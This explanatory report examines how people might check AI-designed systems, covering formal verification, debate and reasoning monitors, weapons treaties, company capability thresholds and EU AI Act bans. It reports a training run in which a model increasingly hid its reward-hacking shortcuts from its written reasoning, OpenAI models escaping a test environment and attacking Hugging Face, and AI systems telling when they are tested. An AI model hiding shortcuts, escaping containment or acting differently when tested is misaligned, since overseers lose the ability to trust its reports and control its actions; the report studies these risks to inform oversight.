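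The proof can be very long and strange, because nobody has to read it. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The program that checks a proof can still be tiny, and *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions one with 300 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses for AI language models, because the checker will reject any nonsense they produce.

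Until recently, formal proofs about software took too much work for most purposes. The best-known piece of formally verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a verification start-up. Programmers usually look for crashes in such libraries by fuzzing, or running small test programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. The project turned these tests into specifications that cover every input up to a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs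 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. For 239 test programs, the proofs show that no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not have tried them all.

Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof showed that the program does what its designers specified, which is much harder than showing that it doesn't crash. A library that opens photographs could turn every one upside down and still meet Anthropic's specification. The proofs also assume one type of processor, a fixed amount of memory and a particular model of how Linux behaves. Still, proofs that only a few specialists once had the resources to produce are becoming routine.

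### Gaps around the proof

Specifications are easy to get wrong. For example, a specification might require a sorting program to put its output in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

Experts make subtler mistakes of this kind. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in a public dispute with the developer Cryspen, reported that part of Cryspen's formal specification for an encryption standard computed a different function from the standard. The error had been there since the first version in August 2024. The developers had set their tools to assume, without proof, that this part of the program matched the specification, so no check could have exposed the mismatch.

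Errors can also lie in parts that a proof doesn't cover. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It reports that tests found two bugs, one in a part of the program without a specification and the other in the software that runs Lean programs, which is separate from the checker. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to name which properties have been proved and which parts must still be trusted, instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

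As proofs become easier to produce, more of the human work goes into specifications and models. People still have to understand exactly what has been proved, even if they don't understand the proof. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the cryptography company Succinct, reports that definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs, and that the company spent most of its time making Claude's definitions clear enough for people to audit. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also see specification and modelling as the new bottleneck, though their employer sells help with both.

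### An imagined reactor

Suppose a superintelligence designs a reactor that fits in a shipping container, and no engineer can say why it works. Its owners can still measure its output. A container filled with 20 tonnes of diesel could give off 100 megawatts of heat for about two and a half hours. A reactor that sustains that output for a month, with no energy coming in from outside, cannot be running on any chemical fuel.

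The owners also want to know that the reactor's pressure vessel won't crack. Let the vessel be a hollow steel sphere with radius r = 1 metre and wall thickness w = 2.5 centimetres. If the gas inside is at pressure p, the stress in the wall is

s = pr / (2w) = 20p.

Suppose the steel cracks at a stress of 250 megapascals, and the model includes the assumption that the pressure never exceeds 10 megapascals. The stress then never exceeds 200, so the vessel holds. A checker can confirm this for all the infinitely many pressures between 0 and 10.

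However, the model treats the strength of the steel as constant. If years of neutron bombardment reduced it to 180 megapascals, the vessel could crack at a pressure of 9 megapascals, well within the permitted range, even though the proof contained no mistake. Engineers who understood the reactor could include this weakening in the model, but if no one understood it, its owners might not know that they had left anything out.

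*On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's related worry that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. A steel vessel is much more likely to fail because of a known effect that nobody put in the model than because of new laws of physics.

Long tests can reveal some of these omissions, but they rule out rare accidents very slowly. If a reactor has a probability p of an accident each year, the chance of n reactor-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives approximately

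p = 3/n.

If a hundred reactors ran for ten years without an accident, the true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 333 reactor-years. Showing with the same confidence that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 accident-free reactor-years. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, so it would not cover earthquakes if no reactor had been through one.

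Neither the measurements nor the containment proof would reveal a use that the owners hadn't thought of. If the reactor could also produce material for bombs, inspectors would know to look for that, because physicists have known since the 1940s that some reactors can. But inspectors couldn't look for a use that depends on an effect only the superintelligence had discovered. A specification can rule out a use nobody has thought of only if it limits what the machine can do so strictly that no list of forbidden uses is needed.

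### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro want formal proof to be the basis for controlling advanced AI. In their proposal, dangerous equipment such as DNA synthesis machines, military drones and the chips that run AI would carry out an action only with a machine-checked proof that the action met agreed rules. People would write the specifications with help from AI. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but never the checker. Because present AI models are too messy to verify, other AI systems would extract what the models had learned and rewrite it as ordinary programs.

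Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. They add that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may find. Both arguments are sound within a model. But a system that provably satisfies a property in the model can still violate it in the real world, as the cracked vessel shows. Some true properties may also have no proof short enough for anyone to find.

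Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes this gap between the model and the world his main objection. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to check part of the computer system that guided the landing, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. If so, perfect software would raise the success rate only from 50 to 60 per cent.

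Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesis machine were perfect, the buyer would still have to confirm that the wires and chips inside the machine matched those in the proof. Dickson expects this to take intensive and continuous physical inspection.

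In a comment on Dickson's essay, Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and cited Carroll's argument. This is only a partial answer, because knowing the laws doesn't tell us the state of a patient's cells or give us a fast way to calculate what they will do. His better reply is that engineers don't need to verify every possible machine, because they can design machines whose safety is easy to prove. Proving that a DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list doesn't require a model of the human body, because the proof only involves comparing strings of letters. But such a machine would also block harmless new sequences that researchers need, and someone would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

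*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that developers who gave up generally capable AI for provable systems could compete commercially with those who didn't. Overall, formal proof seems very promising for software and for simple, strict limits on machines, but much less so for broad guarantees such as "this will never harm anyone".

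### Asking AI to explain or check the design

The superintelligence could also try to explain its reactor. Since a convincing explanation can be false, engineers should test it by using it to predict something they don't already know. If it implies that removing a certain magnet will halve the output, they can remove that magnet from a small copy and measure the output. If the explanation passed many varied tests like this, the engineers would partly understand the design, because they could predict what it would do if conditions changed.

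People may not have time to do this for every design. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that an Anthropic model found 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source software, and that outside firms had reviewed only 1,900 of them by May 2026. Of those reviewed, 90.8 per cent were real, but nobody outside Anthropic had checked the other 21,000 or more.

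Other AI systems could help check the design. If two AI reviewers each miss one dangerous flaw in ten, and their mistakes are independent, they both miss only one in a hundred. But if they learned from similar data, the second might miss 80 per cent of the flaws that the first missed, and they would both miss eight in a hundred. Adding more reviewers of the same kind would then help very little.

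In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. They hoped the judge could recognise a flaw once a debater pointed it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. The debaters could quote the story, and a program checked their quotations against it, but debaters arguing about a reactor based on unfamiliar principles would have no such text to quote.

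*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' skill at several games and used the results to estimate how often a chain of weaker, trusted models could successfully oversee a system rated 400 points higher on a scale like the one for chess. The estimated success rate was 52 per cent for debate but 10 per cent for finding a deliberate flaw in a computer program, and both rates fell as the gap widened. These are extrapolations from small games and older models, but they suggest that results for one kind of oversight may not apply to another.

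Debate also becomes harder when arguments are long, because even an honest debater may not be able to find the mistake in an opponent's reasoning. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids this problem in theory, as long as small errors in estimating the probability of each step don't change the judge's conclusion much. No one knows whether real engineering questions meet this condition.

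Another way to check an AI model's work is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Training can make this evidence less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end.

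Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. If shortcuts themselves increased by that much, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as common, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Even before the penalty had any effect, though, the model failed to mention about one shortcut in nine, so reasoning that mentions no shortcuts does not prove that the model took none.

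Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this ability than any current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test did not exist yet.

### Testing a machine that predicts people

A claim to predict people is easier to test than a reactor, because forecasts can be compared with what people later do, and a wrong forecast need not hurt anyone. The tester doesn't have to understand how the machine works, but does have to make sure that its successes are really predictions.

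The machine's owner should seal the forecasts before the events. The owner can give them to an outside evaluator or publish a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the text. Changing even one letter of the text would change the code. Sealing also keeps the forecasts from the people they are about, who might otherwise react to them. The evaluator should choose the questions and count every forecast. Otherwise, someone could secretly seal 1,024 different sets of forecasts for ten yes-or-no events, covering every possible combination of outcomes, and then show only the set that got all ten right.

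The test cases should also be new to the machine. They should involve people whose answers were not in its training data, and preferably events from after training ended. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new participants and, as a stricter test, on new experiments.

A score means little without a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common answer. Other useful baselines are a person's own earlier answers, the market price and the forecasts of skilled people with the same information.

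Small tests can mislead even with a good baseline. Suppose the baseline is right 60 per cent of the time, and a machine gets 70 out of 100 questions right. If the questions are independent, a machine no better than the baseline would do at least that well about one time in forty. If forty companies each tested such a machine, at least one would probably get a score that high by chance and could advertise it. Getting 700 out of 1,000 right would be far stronger evidence.

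The machine might also score well by influencing people. To test for this, an evaluator could have the machine submit its final forecasts and then randomly choose which participants it may talk to. If the forecasts proved more accurate for those participants, the machine would have been steering them towards what it had predicted, since it could not have used anything it learned from them to improve its forecasts.

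These tests could firmly establish the weak claim that AI predicts people much better than other people do, at least for the kinds of behaviour they covered. They could never establish that a machine foresees everything, because even 10,000 correct forecasts in a row would be compatible with an error rate of 3 in 10,000, by the same calculation as for the reactors. At that rate, forecasts about ten million voters would include 3,000 mistakes.

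## Rules for unforeseen weapons and for predicting people

A law that lists forbidden weapons cannot include one that nobody has imagined. Some treaties therefore ban a purpose instead of a device, so a weapon can be illegal before anyone invents it.

### Bans based on purpose

Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which contains no list of forbidden germs, promise never to make or keep biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease, justifies both the kind and the amount. For example, a vaccine laboratory may be allowed to keep a few grams of a dangerous bacterium, while keeping a tonne of it in a missile factory is illegal.

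The Biological Weapons Convention applies to toxins however they are produced. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that the ban includes toxins made by chemical synthesis, so it would also include a toxin designed by an AI system. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, 189 states have joined the treaty.

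The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 follows the same principle. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. It also lists chemicals that members must declare to inspectors. The Novichok nerve agents were not on those lists in 2018, when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury, but the general ban already covered them. Members agreed in 2019 to add them.

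Suppose inspectors find two tonnes of a protein that an AI system designed and no biologist can explain. They may not need an explanation if animal tests show that the protein kills and its owner can give no peaceful reason for having so much. But if the protein is harmless until it meets a common food additive, the inspectors may not realise that they have found a weapon, and they would struggle to refute an owner who said that it was a medicine and that treating patients required two tonnes. According to PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents*, there are already grey areas for formulations and uses unlike those states developed in the past.

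Enforcement is even weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention did not set up a body to carry out inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining.

Neither convention covers a weapon that works by some new physical effect. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include any future weapon as destructive as the atomic bomb, and in 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against all new weapons of this kind. Western governments objected that nobody could verify a ban on something undefined. They preferred to negotiate about each new weapon once someone had identified it. That approach would probably be too slow if AI greatly accelerated weapons research.

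### Reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to weapons of every kind. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The law prohibits, for example, weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a military target. The state may not use a weapon that would be illegal in all circumstances, and it must restrict the use of one that would be illegal only in some.

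Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, considers what reviewers should do about an AI system whose developers can't explain its behaviour. The system may have distinguished soldiers from civilians very well in tests, but without a technical explanation those results may be "more luck than judgement". Buchan says the technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit it to defence, confine it to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If no such limit is possible or adequate, they may decide that the state can't deploy it.

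This is a sensible default because it makes failing to understand a weapon a reason to restrict it. But restrictions work only if the reviewers know which circumstances are dangerous. Buchan also thinks a weapon needs a new review only after a material change, and that making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not count as one. That is reasonable for a drone that engineers understand. Thompson's evolved circuit, however, worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Nobody can be sure which changes to an unexplained design are material. This strengthens the case for reviewing weapons throughout their lives, as some states and scholars want.

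Few governments seem to do even the basic review. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel, which have not joined, review theirs as a matter of policy. Each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret, so outsiders can't tell how rigorous the reviews are.

An Article 36 review also covers only whether a weapon is legal. A weapon built for the kind of "splendid first cyber strike" Mitre described might hit only military computers and pass the review, yet still upset the balance of power.

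### Capability thresholds at Anthropic

AI companies face the problem earlier, because a model might help someone design a weapon that no state has thought to review. Several companies have therefore set capability thresholds that require stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things.

Anthropic describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new types. CB-2 can cover weapons that nobody has imagined, because it concerns the ability to invent them.

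As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, although the trial with novices found no clear benefit from older models. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

Experts tested Mythos 5.1 by developing attack scenarios with it and rating its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Reviewers found few new ideas, quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, and doses that were guesses.

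In another, less reassuring exercise, teams of biologists had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease, with help from AI models and people skilled in using them. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of general microbiologists, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the same underlying model is available to everyone as Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes some of the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16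 thought so. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, which would suddenly make them more capable, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

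Simple arithmetic supports his doubt. Suppose a weapon requires ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If that chance is 50 per cent, the model completes the weapon about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at finished weapons would see almost no successes and then a sudden leap, even if the model had improved steadily at each step.

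One remedy is to measure the steps separately. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on how many obstacles to building a weapon a model removes. Anthropic already did something similar informally when it restricted access to some of Mythos 5.1's biology abilities without finding that the model had crossed CB-2. However, warning levels would not help with a weapon that could be built without facing any of the known obstacles.

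Another of Anthropic's thresholds comes closer to the strong claim. It applies to AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold because AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of the company's AI progress and the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Both reasons concern AI research, so a model could be unusually good at designing weapons or power plants and both reasons would still hold.

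Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 is also below this threshold. He cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that AI research inside Anthropic is going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly 3 times. Anthropic's standard is just above the lower figure, so the estimate alone can't settle the dispute.

### OpenAI's threshold and safety team

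OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in biology if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making a regulated or new threat without human help. This is roughly OpenAI's counterpart to CB-2. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High level as vague, because it could mean that a model enables 0.01 per cent of novices, or all of them, to create a biological or chemical threat.

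These rules are now changing. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework, because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still using it two weeks later, when *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model placed at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

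The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle the separate risks. That arrangement may work well for known dangers, but a weapon that fits none of these categories could go unassessed.

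The Hugging Face attack also showed that, more generally, safeguards based on ability thresholds fail when a model's ability is measured too low. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost and should raise an alert within 30 minutes.

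### Outside evaluators and the power to block a model

Outsiders can now check some of these judgements from inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and other evaluators get less access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers OpenAI's arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

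Such evaluators can contradict a company in public, which is a gain. But they still depend on the company's consent, and being able to publish a warning does not let them stop a release. Even access to everything a company knows helps little with a danger that nobody there has noticed.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals by members of the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models OpenAI had not released. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see such models earlier.

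Unlike a ban on listed weapons, a power to block models would let officials act without knowing which weapon a model might invent. But they would need some evidence of danger, and much of that would come from the same tests whose predictive power Mowshowitz doubts. Blocking a model might also delay repairs to security flaws that it could have found.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. This would give evaluators time to study each model first. But if AI compressed ten years of research into one, 90 days would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress, and a foreign rival that didn't wait could gain that much.

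David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to benefit themselves. If the required tests cost a hypothetical $20 million per model, Anthropic could easily pay but a new competitor might not be able to. The objection is a good reason to examine who writes the tests, who pays for them and which models they cover. But it is little evidence of whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a necessary rule.

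### European limits on predicting and manipulating people

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of prediction and influence. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not require proof that the developer intended this effect, so it could therefore cover AI systems that learn to manipulate people without instructions to do so.

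The ban would probably not cover persuasion that relies on facts, and harm would be hard to prove. Velez and colleagues' secretly biased chatbot was deceptive, but its average effect was too small to show that it had changed any particular user's decision. OpenAI also includes harmful manipulation among the risk tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, alongside cyber attacks and loss of control.

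A second ban covers using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The police may not use AI to mark Brandt as a likely burglar only because of his debts, address and type of car, but they may use it to help assess objective evidence that connects him with an actual burglary. Because of the word "solely", systems that add other evidence to a profile may fall outside the ban. The ban also does not generally cover predictions about places.

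According to the Act's preamble, people should be judged on what they have actually done, so the case for this ban would hold even if the predictions were accurate. Inaccuracy makes the case stronger. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people will commit a burglary, and a system correctly classifies 90 per cent of both the burglars and the others. It will flag 90 future burglars and 990 people who will never commit a burglary.

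Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Buchan argues that Article 36 covers some of these systems, including Israel's Lavender, which marks suspected members of armed groups as possible targets, and Where's Daddy?, which tracks targets to their homes. He thinks they need a legal review because they inform decisions about whom to attack, even if people make the final choice. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so software that only predicts where someone will be might escape review there.

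### When one side predicts better

Being predictable can benefit a person when the predictor shares their interests. For example, a doctor who foresees a patient's relapse can prevent it. When interests conflict, the side that predicts better usually gains at the other's expense.

Suppose four people would pay at most €10, €25, €30 and €40 for the same concert ticket, and an extra seat costs the organiser nothing. If she has to charge everyone the same price, she earns most at €25. Three people buy, she takes €75, and the buyers together pay €20 less than the tickets are worth to them. If she can predict each person's limit and charge exactly that, she sells all four tickets for €105. One more person attends, but the buyers lose their €20 gain and the organiser receives the entire benefit. Buyers who could predict the lowest price she would accept might bargain some of it back.

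Employers negotiating wages, governments watching opponents and states preparing for war could gain in similar ways. Those with the most relevant data could gain more than those with the cleverest AI. In the Dutch birth contest, a small survey allowed better predictions than a whole country's official records. Giving everyone the same AI model would therefore not make them equally good at prediction if only one side had the relevant information. Rules about who can collect and combine personal data may matter more here than rules about models.

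Weaker parties can defend themselves to some extent by keeping their plans secret, choosing at random where that does little harm, or refusing to deal with someone who knows too much about them. A government that debates its plans in public has fewer of these options than one that decides in secret.

A superintelligence would presumably predict people better than they could predict it. But people can copy an AI system and run it through the same situation a thousand times, which nobody can do with Brandt. They would learn much less from those runs if the system could tell that it was being tested.
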